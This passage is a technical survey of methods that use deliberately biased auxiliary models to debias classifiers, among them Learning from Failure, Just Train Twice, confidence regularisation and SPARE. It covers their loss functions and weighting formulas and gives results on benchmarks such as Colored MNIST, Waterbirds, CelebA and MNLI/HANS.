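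Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on which cue is the target. Judging by the order on UTKFace, it should hold for an age classifier trained on data biased by ethnicity, and fail for an ethnicity classifier trained on data biased by age. Nam and colleagues tried this kind of reversal by swapping the roles of colour and digit.

In the UTKFace experiment, ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the training labels perfectly, but none of them fully accounted for what the networks had learned. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the images probably contained another, unlabelled shortcut.

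## Generic networks: Learning from Failure

An auxiliary model need not be smaller or weaker than the main model. In *Learning from Failure* (LfF), Nam and colleagues train two models with the same architecture side by side, and only the loss function makes one of them rely on the bias. They developed the method from an experiment in which they swapped the target and the bias.

### Swapping the target and the bias

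Nam and colleagues trained a small network on Colored MNIST, once to recognise the digit and once the colour. In 99% of the training images, the digit appeared in its usual colour. Each colour also had one usual digit, so the correlation was equally strong in both directions. When colour was the bias, the network recognised 50.34% of digits on the unbiased test, compared with 96.41% after training on images without the correlation. When the digit was the bias, accuracy on colours hardly changed, at 99.97% compared with 100.0%.

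The result was the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Accuracy in identifying objects fell from 80.00% to 22.72%, while accuracy in identifying the type of image damage fell only from 99.62% to 98.34%. Results were similar on a second version of the dataset, which used blur and noise instead of effects such as snow and fog.

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on an unbiased test set than training on unbiased data does, and benign otherwise. These definitions describe only the harm, which they explain by the model finding the bias attribute easier to learn than the target. Their experiment swapping the two attributes supports this explanation, because the harm would have been equal in both directions if only the strength of the correlation mattered.

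Nam and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS 2020, where one reviewer argued that a quickly learned cue is not necessarily unwanted. Another pointed out that the same attribute could be malignant in one setting and benign in another, depending on the amount of data, the learning rate or the architecture. The researchers replied that "malignant" and "benign" describe a bias under given training conditions, not the attribute in general.

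### The loss curves

Nam and colleagues plotted the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples to see when a network learns each cue. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned examples soon drops to almost zero. The loss on conflicting examples rises at first, and starts to fall only when the aligned loss is close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

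A short calculation shows how the loss can rise at first. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so the loss on every image starts at about $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$. Suppose zeros are usually red. Once the network has learned to associate colours with digits, it gives a red 7 a high probability of being a 0. If the probability of 7 falls to 0.01, the loss on that image rises to about $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, twice its starting value.

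One reviewer doubted the phrase "easier to learn" and preferred "learn more thoroughly", arguing that colour contributes most to the neurons' activations early in training. The reviewer also suspected that texture biases, including colour, tend to be malignant and shape biases benign. The researchers replied that they used "easier" to mean learned early in training, and that the reviewer's phrase would also be appropriate.

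The choice of phrase matters more than this answer implies. If a network learns colour before it learns anything about shape, for a while it has learned the bias and little else, as premise 3 requires. If it learns both at once and colour has the larger effect on the output, it still gets the counterexamples wrong, but it has already learned part of the target. The loss on counterexamples would be high in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the loss curves. Learning from Failure also repeats the experiment on images of 3D shapes, with the object's size as the target and the wall's colour as the bias, and finds the same pattern. But the bias was again a colour, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern depends on how easy a cue is to learn or on what type of cue it is.

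### The algorithm

Each training step of LfF updates both models and has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples (256 in the experiments).
2. Update the auxiliary model with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that reduces the influence of examples the model gets wrong.
3. Compare the two models' losses on each example to obtain a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Update the main model with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by that weight.

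Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed the loss in the second step for datasets that contain wrong labels. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the labelled class, the loss is

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which is half the mean absolute error. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ gives

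$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p^q \left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient of $-\ln p$. The gradient of the new loss is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$.

Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu had used. The multiplier is then $0.9^{0.7} = 0.93$ for an example with $p = 0.9$ and $0.1^{0.7} = 0.20$ for one with $p = 0.1$. An example the model already classifies correctly keeps almost all its influence, while one it gets wrong loses four fifths.

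Even so, the hard example has more influence than the easy one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the output for an example's own class has magnitude $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for the easy example and 0.9 for the hard one. After multiplication, the magnitudes are 0.09 and 0.18, so the hard example's gradient is still twice as large.

The choice of loss matters most later, once the network is confident. With 99 aligned examples at $p = 0.999$ and one conflicting example at $p = 0.001$, the aligned examples exert a total force of 0.099 under ordinary cross-entropy and the conflicting one exerts 0.999, so training now mostly fits the exception. Under generalised cross-entropy, the aligned total stays at 0.099 but the conflicting example's force drops to 0.008. The aligned examples outweigh it by about 12 to 1, and the network keeps its colour rule.

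A reviewer asked why a loss meant to prevent overfitting would suit a network that is supposed to overfit to the bias. It suits the network because a green 0 and a mislabelled red 0 both have labels that break the colour rule, so a loss that reduces the influence of wrong labels also reduces the influence of counterexamples. Setting $q$ to 1, which makes the loss equivalent to mean absolute error, would strengthen this effect but make training much slower. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with mean absolute error on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its test accuracy never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes over the data, whereas ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes.

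### The relative difficulty weight

The weight in the third step, which Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score, is the auxiliary model's share of the two models' combined loss:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Here $f_B$ is the auxiliary model, $f_D$ is the main model and CE is ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on both an aligned and a conflicting example.

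| Example | Auxiliary model's $p$ | Auxiliary model's loss | Main model's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.13 |
| Conflicting | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.77 |

The conflicting example has almost six times the weight of the aligned one. If the auxiliary model's probabilities move to 0.999 and 0.001, the weights become 0.0014 and 0.91, a ratio of about 630 to 1. If 99% of the examples are aligned, the few conflicting examples then have more total weight than all the aligned ones.

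Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* that the way the weights change during training is also useful. At the start both models have similar losses, so every weight is close to 0.5 and the main model learns from all the data. The weights separate only as the auxiliary model picks up the bias. Nam and colleagues keep the weights stable by calculating them from a moving average of each example's loss.

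Do and colleagues also work out what the weights should be. An auxiliary model that used only the bias would output $p(y \mid b)$, the probability of the label given the bias attribute, and dividing each example's loss by this number would remove the correlation from the training objective. For ten digits with 99% aligned images, the probability is 0.99 for an aligned image and $0.01/9 \approx 0.0011$ for a conflicting one, so the conflicting image should count about 890 times as much. Given the same auxiliary outputs and an undecided main model, LfF's formula yields a ratio of only about 64. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, Do and colleagues' weights, capped to keep training stable, gave 95.57% accuracy against 93.38% for LfF. But LfF's gentler weighting did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% aligned images, at 53.36% against 51.64%.

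### Results on artificial and natural biases

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned images in the training set and measured unbiased test accuracy, averaged over three runs. Group DRO, unlike LfF, used the bias labels.

| Dataset | Aligned share | Standard training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
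| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF improved on standard training in every row, but it recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bias. When 99% of the training examples were bias-aligned, it recovered about half of that loss on Colored MNIST and a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

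Learning from Failure also beat Group DRO in every row, which is not very surprising given how small the conflicting groups are. When 99.5% of Colored MNIST images are aligned, the 300 conflicting images are spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour. Each conflicting group therefore has about three images, few enough for a network to memorise.

On CelebA, where gender was the bias, unbiased accuracy is the average accuracy over the four groups. For hair colour, LfF raised it from 70.25% with standard training to 84.24%, slightly below Group DRO's 85.43%. Accuracy on the conflicting groups alone rose from 52.52% to 81.24%. LfF helped much less on a second task, recognising heavy makeup. Unbiased accuracy rose from 62.00% to 66.20%, and accuracy on the conflicting groups rose from 33.75% to 45.48%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

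Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), from photographs of six actions that usually happen in a particular kind of place. Climbers usually appear on rock walls, divers underwater, and pole vaulters against the sky. Crowd workers sorted the images, and the 1,941 that showed an action in its usual setting became the training set. The 654 evaluation images show the same actions elsewhere, such as climbing on something other than rock.

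Average accuracy on BAR rose from 51.85% with standard training to 62.98% with LfF. ReBias, which uses a network of limited capacity to capture the bias, reached 59.74%. LfF improved on standard training for all six actions, but on diving it scored lower than ReBias, at 34.59% against 51.57%. Some classes are small, with only 42 evaluation images for fishing.

It is unclear why LfF helps on BAR, because LfF assumes that the training set contains some counterexamples, and BAR is designed to exclude them. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the emphasis on relatively hard training images. These may be photographs in which the rock wall or the water is less prominent, making the place a weaker clue to the action. If so, LfF can be useful without full counterexamples, but the experiment doesn't test whether it finds them.

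### What the amplification contributes

The auxiliary model differs from an ordinary network only in its loss function. To test the effect of that difference, Nam and colleagues trained the auxiliary model with standard cross-entropy and left the rest of LfF unchanged. With 99% of training examples bias-aligned, the main model's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was 49.90%, compared with 74.01% for the full method and 50.34% for standard training without debiasing. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 25.15%, 41.37% and 22.72%, in the same order.

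The learning curves on Colored MNIST show that a generic network does not stay biased by itself. A network with standard training reached 100% accuracy on aligned images and about 50% on conflicting ones, so it had learned a good deal about digits as well as colours. The auxiliary model, trained with generalised cross-entropy, also reached 100% on aligned images but stayed close to chance accuracy on conflicting ones.

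The weight formula is a second reason for the failure. Two networks with the same architecture, data and loss will have similar losses on most examples, at least while the weights are still equal. Each weight is then about 0.5, and multiplying every loss by 0.5 doesn't change the best solution. The main model therefore trains almost as if there were no auxiliary model. The ablation thus shows that LfF can't use the errors of an ordinarily trained network when both networks train simultaneously, but not that those errors are useless.

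How the method uses the auxiliary model also matters. When Nam and colleagues replaced the weights with the rule from RUBi, an earlier method that masks the main model's predictions with the biased model's, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.41%, barely above standard training. They conclude that reweighting generally works better than altering predictions, but they tested only one rule that alters predictions, on one dataset.

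The main model in the full method scored about 80% on both aligned and conflicting digits. On aligned digits this is 20 points below standard training, and a reviewer asked whether debiasing trades one kind of accuracy for the other. The researchers replied that the extra 20 points came from colour, so losing them doesn't mean the model recognises digits less well. Accuracy would still be lower for a user whose future data resemble the training set. With 99% aligned images, a model with standard training would classify more than 99% correctly, and LfF about 80%.

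### Later runs of the method

The gains depend heavily on the network. When Do and colleagues reran the experiments on a version of Colored MNIST with coloured backgrounds, standard training reached 80.18% accuracy with 99.5% aligned data, compared with 35.34% in the original experiments. LfF raised this to 93.38%, a gain of 13 points instead of 28. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain was 14 points, the same as in the original.

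Other groups' results for LfF on Colored MNIST at this share range from 52.50% to 91.35%. The low scores came from simple fully connected networks and the high ones from convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations within each batch. Do and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation explains part of the spread. Without it, their auxiliary models sometimes collapsed during training. The loss jumped into the hundreds on all examples and never recovered, which pushed the weights of aligned examples close to 1 when they should have been close to 0.

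LfF is still used as a baseline and as a component. *BiasEdit* and *Bias In, Bias Out?*, both from 2026, include comparisons with it. *EMO-Debias*, a speech-emotion benchmark, adapts LfF's loss to recordings that can have several labels at once. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps the weight formula but replaces the auxiliary model with a separately trained network that stays fixed while the main model learns.

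One motive for such replacements is that generalised cross-entropy does not make the auxiliary model fully biased. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared an auxiliary model trained with this loss to one trained on the true bias labels. It found that the model trained with generalised cross-entropy had learned more of the target, which narrowed the gap between the weights of aligned and conflicting examples.

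The amplification can also weaken as training continues. Nam and colleagues told a reviewer that they did not need to stop training the auxiliary model early, because generalised cross-entropy kept it focused on the easy examples even in the later stages. Do and colleagues found that this depends on the dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% or more aligned images, the auxiliary model's test accuracy hardly improved over 160 passes through the data. But on Colored MNIST with 95% aligned images, it reached about 90% after only ten passes, so the model had learned the digits. Their own method uses the same kind of auxiliary model, and on that dataset they had to stop training it after one or two passes.

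## Networks trained briefly or on few examples

LfF needs a special loss to keep its auxiliary model biased. A simpler option is to train an ordinary network with the standard loss and stop before it has learned much besides the bias. Designers can do this by making fewer passes over all the training data or several passes over a small random sample.

The choice affects which examples the auxiliary model can memorise. A network that makes several passes over all the data trains on every counterexample several times, and the ones it memorises drop out of its error set. A network trained on a small sample can memorise only the counterexamples in that sample. A random sample of 200 from the 10,000 digit images would contain about two conflicting images, so the network could memorise both and still misclassify the other 98. But a network trained on so little data also makes more mistakes on ordinary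 examples.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, makes fewer passes over all the data. It has four steps:

1. Train a network $f_{\text{id}}$ on the whole training set for $T$ passes, using standard training.
2. Collect its error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
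4. Train a second network on the new set, again with standard training.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ for examples in $E$ and 1 for all others. With $\lambda = 1$ this is standard training. The best values of $\lambda$ were 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on two language datasets. The two networks have the same architecture, and $T$ is the main difference in how they train. If the first network trained for too long, it could fit every example and leave the error set empty.

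In Nam and colleagues' ablation, an ordinary network trained alongside the main model was almost useless as an auxiliary model. JTT also uses an ordinary network as its auxiliary, but stops training it early and then trains the main model.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on two image and two language datasets. For MultiNLI (also called MNLI), the bias attribute here is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies the label "contradiction". CivilComments contains online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic, and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

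| Dataset | Standard training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is weak evidence that the error set helps, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO there. JTT also lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 points on CelebA.

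### When to stop the first network

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 passes. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60, and lower outside that range. A network that stops training too early still gets many ordinary images wrong, so the error set includes many of them. If training stops too late, the network has already fitted many of the counterexamples, and the error set misses them.

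They finally chose sixty passes, but the training was still brief in effect because the learning rate was 0.00001, compared with 0.001 for their standard training, and the penalty on large weights was strong. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of passes gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. Sixty passes at the lower rate give 0.0006, less than the 0.001 from a single pass at the higher rate.

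On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the best $T$ was one pass, and on the language datasets it was two. The best $T$ therefore depends on dataset size and the other training settings, so a value that works on one dataset is a poor guide to the best value for another. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with bias labels.

### Why a fixed error set works better

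JTT computes the error set once, but Liu and colleagues also tried replacing it during the second stage with the main model's current errors. On Waterbirds, updating it every 50 passes gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, and every 30 passes gave 86.8%, so occasional updates did no harm. Updating every 20 passes reduced accuracy to 72.1%, and every 10 passes to 77.1%, even though they retuned the other settings each time.

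They leave the reason open, but the digit example suggests one. Suppose the error set contains the 100 conflicting images, each counted 99 times, and the main model has learned the shape rule. The model is wrong on 3% of the images, which are 297 aligned images and 3 conflicting ones. If these become the new error set, the shape rule's total loss is $300 \times 99 = 29{,}700$. The colour rule is wrong only on the 100 conflicting images, 3 of which are in the new error set, so its loss is $3 \times 99 + 97 = 394$ and training now favours colour. Once the model has returned to the colour rule, the next update restores the original error set and favours shape again. A real network would not switch so cleanly between rules, but frequent updates would pull it back and forth in the same way.

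CVaR DRO, a related method, shows this kind of instability. At every step it selects the fraction of training examples with the highest loss and minimises their average loss. On Waterbirds, the selected examples sometimes included as little as 20% of the worst group, while JTT's fixed error set included nearly 90% of it throughout. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%.

### A small sample and several passes

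Utama and colleagues first tested premise 2, that training picks up the easier cue first, with a cue they could control. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI pairs, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The number matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the run. They also made two test sets from the same sentence pairs, a biased set in which every number matched the true label and an anti-biased set in which none did.

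Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on the biased test and close to 0% on the anti-biased one. The pattern was clearest when the number was most reliable, but it appeared even at 60% reliability. The two test sets differ only in the numbers, so sentence difficulty can't explain the gap. Because a single symbol is about as easy to learn as a cue can be, the experiment does not show how early BERT would learn a natural cue such as word overlap.

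A checkpoint from this early stage relies on the cue, but its predictions are too uncertain to be very useful. After one pass over 5,000 examples, the network usually gave its chosen label a probability of around 0.4, not much above the 0.33 of a random guess. Three passes over 2,000 examples, a similar amount of training, produced a far more confident network. Repeating a small set lets the network overfit to it, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

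Utama and colleagues set the weights from the auxiliary model's probabilities, so its confidence matters, whereas JTT uses only the model's predicted labels. In the simplest version, an example's weight is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. If an uncertain network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.4 on an aligned pair and 0.3 on a conflicting one, the weights are 0.6 and 0.7, which hardly changes training. If a confident network assigns 0.95 and 0.02, the weights are 0.05 and 0.98, so the conflicting pair counts about 20 times as much.

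The number of examples and passes was chosen without using the challenge sets. The auxiliary model had to be right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and assign a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. These criteria led to 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora.

The MNLI sample is about 0.5% of the training set. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts, it would contain about eleven pairs that support the word-overlap heuristic and one that contradicts it. Anything the auxiliary model learns about overlap probably comes mostly from pairs that share many words but not all.

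To check that the choice of sample mattered little, Utama and colleagues trained ten auxiliary models on different random samples. They also built a simple model that used only overlap features, and split the MNLI validation pairs by whether that model classified them correctly. The auxiliary models scored 79% to 85% on the pairs it got right and 56% to 59% on the pairs it got wrong. One run failed to learn and stayed at 33%, which is easy to notice and discard.

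These results only partly support premise 3, that the auxiliary model has learned the bias and little else. A model that relied on overlap alone would do badly on the pairs where overlap misleads, but these models scored well above the 33% expected from guessing. They had evidently also learned other biases or part of the intended task from the 2,000 examples.

### Reweighting, confidence regularisation and annealing

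Utama and colleagues tried three ways of using the auxiliary model's output. Example reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by the weight described above:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_b)\,\log p_d$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities that the auxiliary and main models give to the correct label. A second option is a product of experts.

The third, confidence regularisation, keeps every example at full weight but changes the main model's targets. A teacher network with the same architecture is first trained on the whole dataset in the standard way. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels. Where the auxiliary model is confidently right, the method flattens the teacher's probabilities, so a target of 0.95 might become 0.6. The main model still learns the correct answer for such an example, but it isn't trained to be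 highly confident in it.

Reweighting in effect discards much of the data, because an auxiliary model that has picked up several biases is confidently right on many examples. Annealing returns these examples gradually. It raises the auxiliary model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{p_j^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}}$$

During training, $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to a minimum, which was 0.8 in the main experiments. Suppose the auxiliary model gives one label a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. If the first label is correct, the example's weight rises from 0.02 to about 0.05 as $\alpha$ falls to 0.8. If one of the others is correct, the weight falls only from 0.99 to about 0.98. The ratio between the two weights falls from about 50 to about 20. With a minimum of 0, all the weights would be equal at the end, as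 in standard training.

The next table shows results without annealing. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, the word-overlap challenge set for MNLI. PAWS is the equivalent for Quora, where models judge whether two questions are duplicates. The two right-hand columns give F1 on non-duplicate pairs. This score, out of 100, combines the share of non-duplicate pairs a model finds with the share of its non-duplicate predictions that are correct.

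| Training of the main model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Quora F1 | PAWS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 61.5% | 92.9 | 17.6 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% | 86.7 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% | 90.6 | 33.1 |

On HANS, all three methods came within 1.5 points of versions whose auxiliary model used hand-built overlap features. Not knowing the bias therefore made little difference, though none of the three methods came close to solving HANS. Confidence regularisation reduced ordinary accuracy the least, as expected of a method that keeps all the examples, but it gained much less than the other two on PAWS.

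The large gains on PAWS come partly from answering "not a duplicate" more often. With the product of experts, F1 on duplicate pairs fell from 87.9 to 77.4 on the ordinary Quora data, and from 48.7 to 44.1 on PAWS.

Annealing recovered some of the lost accuracy. It raised the product of experts' accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered it by 1.7 points on HANS. With reweighting, HANS accuracy rose slightly, to 69.7%. Utama and colleagues then varied the minimum value of $\alpha$ on the Quora task. Scores on PAWS fell as the minimum fell, and at 0 they matched those from standard training. The model picked up the shortcut once the easy examples regained their full weight, even though it had learned from the harder examples first.

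Reducing one bias can strengthen another, so Utama and colleagues also tested the MNLI models on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation with the briefly trained auxiliary model improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The version with hand-built overlap features improved accuracy on two and slightly reduced it on the other two.

### Separating groups before errors show them

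An error set can miss counterexamples that the network happens to classify correctly. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPARE, a method that uses the network's outputs instead of its errors.

Their theory concerns a network with one hidden layer that learns to output the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Each input is the sum of a target feature, a bias feature and random noise. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Apart from small error terms and a common factor that grows steadily with time, the contributions of the two features to the output for class $y$ are

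$$\text{target: } s_t^2\,\frac{n_y}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{bias: } s_b^2\,\frac{n_{y,b} - n_{y',b}}{n}$$

where $s_t$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the features, $n_y$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{y,b}$ and $n_{y',b}$ count the examples with this bias feature in class $y$ and in the other class. With two equally large classes, the bias leads when $s_b^2(2p-1) > s_t^2$, the same condition as for the two-weight classifier.

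The condition differs between classes of different sizes. On Waterbirds, the difference $n_{y,b} - n_{y',b}$ is 93% of the number of landbirds for land backgrounds, but only 78% of the number of waterbirds for water backgrounds. A land background therefore has to be about 3% stronger than the bird to lead, and a water background about 13% stronger.

Separating the groups requires less than this. The target contributes the same amount to every example in a class, so the gap between aligned and conflicting outputs depends only on the bias and the noise. For example, after one step, the two-weight classifier with equal strengths and 95% agreement outputs $0.95\eta$ in favour of the right label on aligned examples and $0.05\eta$ on conflicting ones. It makes no errors, so JTT would find nothing, but the outputs still form two separate clusters. SPARE therefore relaxes premise 2 by requiring the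 network to learn the bias early, but not necessarily first. In practice, variation in the images makes a small gap harder to detect.

A second theorem describes the end of the nearly linear stage, when a feature's consistency matters more than its strength. Let $R$ be the size of the random variation in a feature divided by the feature's strength, with $R_b$ for the bias cue and $R_t$ for the target. If counterexamples are a very small share of the data, the target's contribution to the output on aligned examples is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_b/R_t$. If birds (the target) vary ten times as much as backgrounds (the bias cue) relative to their strength, this bound is 0.14, while the full output should be 1. A consistent cue is therefore also easy in the sense that a network can rely on it without much error from noise.

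The proofs assume more training examples than input dimensions. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, while the usual input to a ResNet-50 has about 150,000 dimensions, so the theorems help explain the method but don't guarantee that it works on this dataset.

SPARE trains a network for one or two passes and then clusters its outputs within each class, choosing the number of clusters with a standard measure of how well separated they are. It then trains on batches in which an example from a cluster of size $|V|$ appears with probability proportional to $(1/|V|)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ also comes from the separation measure. With $\lambda = 1$, each cluster within a class supplies equally many examples on average. Because the training set does not grow, SPARE needs about as much computation as standard training. Yang and colleagues put the figure for JTT at five to six times as much.

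They report these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

Better detection accounts for only part of SPARE's improvement over JTT. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with JTT's way of repeating examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, 3.1 points above JTT. Using SPARE's own sampling instead added another 5.4 points.

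On UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car are misleading, training JTT's first network for two passes instead of one made the final model depend less on the object but more on the background. With one pass, the final model lost 8.1 points on images where only the background was unusual and 13.3 where only the object was. With two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. SPARE's losses were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

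Yang and colleagues used bias labels in the validation data to choose between one and two passes on these benchmarks. They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known bias, and inspected the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 passes. After eight passes, the insect class had split into images with and without green leaves, and the network was mistaking many frogs for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the unusual frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. The network started from random weights, which may explain why the clusters took longer to appear than in the pretrained networks used for Waterbirds and CelebA.

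### Using the whole training run, or only its end

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid choosing a stopping point. Fazla and Hashemi developed one to accompany their theorem about early losses. They train an auxiliary model for several passes and record each example's loss after every pass. To keep the model on the bias, they give each example a new weight after each pass:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss on the example}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

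An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, while one with five times the median loss gets 0.007. Examples with high loss early in training therefore have little influence later, as in LfF. A clustering algorithm then groups the training examples by their full loss curves, so the result does not depend on the errors at a single point in training.

The method builds a small training set by drawing first from the high-loss cluster, then filling any remaining places from the low-loss one. To choose the low-loss examples, it estimates how hard the target is to recognise, using another network trained to learn what the auxiliary model missed. With a tenth of the training data (about 480 images on Waterbirds), standard training reached 91.91% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.15% on the full set with balanced classes. On UrbanCars the figures were 84.27% and 66.00%, and on MetaShift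 79.40% and 73.15%. Fazla and Hashemi list their method as using no bias labels for training or validation.

The other method, from Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), does not use early training. Kumar objects that JTT and SPARE both have to find a short period in which the groups are distinguishable. His method instead trains a network to convergence, blurs every training image and records which predictions change. On Waterbirds, blurring changed about 70% of predictions both for landbirds on water and for waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% for landbirds on land and 3.5% for waterbirds on water. Using these changes to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

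Kumar explains this by memorisation, arguing that the network fits counterexamples one by one and that such fits are fragile. But the blur also removes the bird's fine detail and leaves the background's colour and coarse structure, so the network may fall back on the background. If so, the method could fail when the bias is a fine detail, such as a small watermark, because blurring would remove the bias and leave the target. The experiment used one dataset, one random seed and one blur strength, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

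## Small models and shallow layers of a transformer

Designers can also limit an auxiliary model's size and let it train to the end on all the data. They assume that a small model can learn the bias but not the target, and they have to choose a size instead of a stopping point. A classifier attached to a lower layer of a large network has a similar limit, because it can use only what the first few layers have computed.

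### An auxiliary model with four million parameters

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, as the auxiliary model and BERT-base, which has 110 million, as the main model. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI with the standard loss, and it reached 67% accuracy on the validation pairs, compared with 84% for BERT-base. On HANS, TinyBERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on 99.80% of the pairs where word overlap gives the correct answer and on 0.44% of the pairs where it does not.

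The HANS score shows that TinyBERT relies on word overlap, but it doesn't show whether TinyBERT learned much else. MNLI also has a "hard" test set, made of pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. TinyBERT scored 46.65% on this set, compared with 33% for guessing, so it had learned something from comparing the two sentences. That could be word overlap or part of the intended task.

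To find out what the small model, TinyBERT, had learned, Sanh and colleagues hand-sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of them, "entailment" on 51% and "neutral" on 3%. Nearly all the false contradictions had a negation word in the hypothesis (43% of the whole sample). In most of the false entailments, the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words (also 43% of the whole sample). In one of these, the premise is that New Kingston has few attractions for visitors, and the hypothesis is that it has many.

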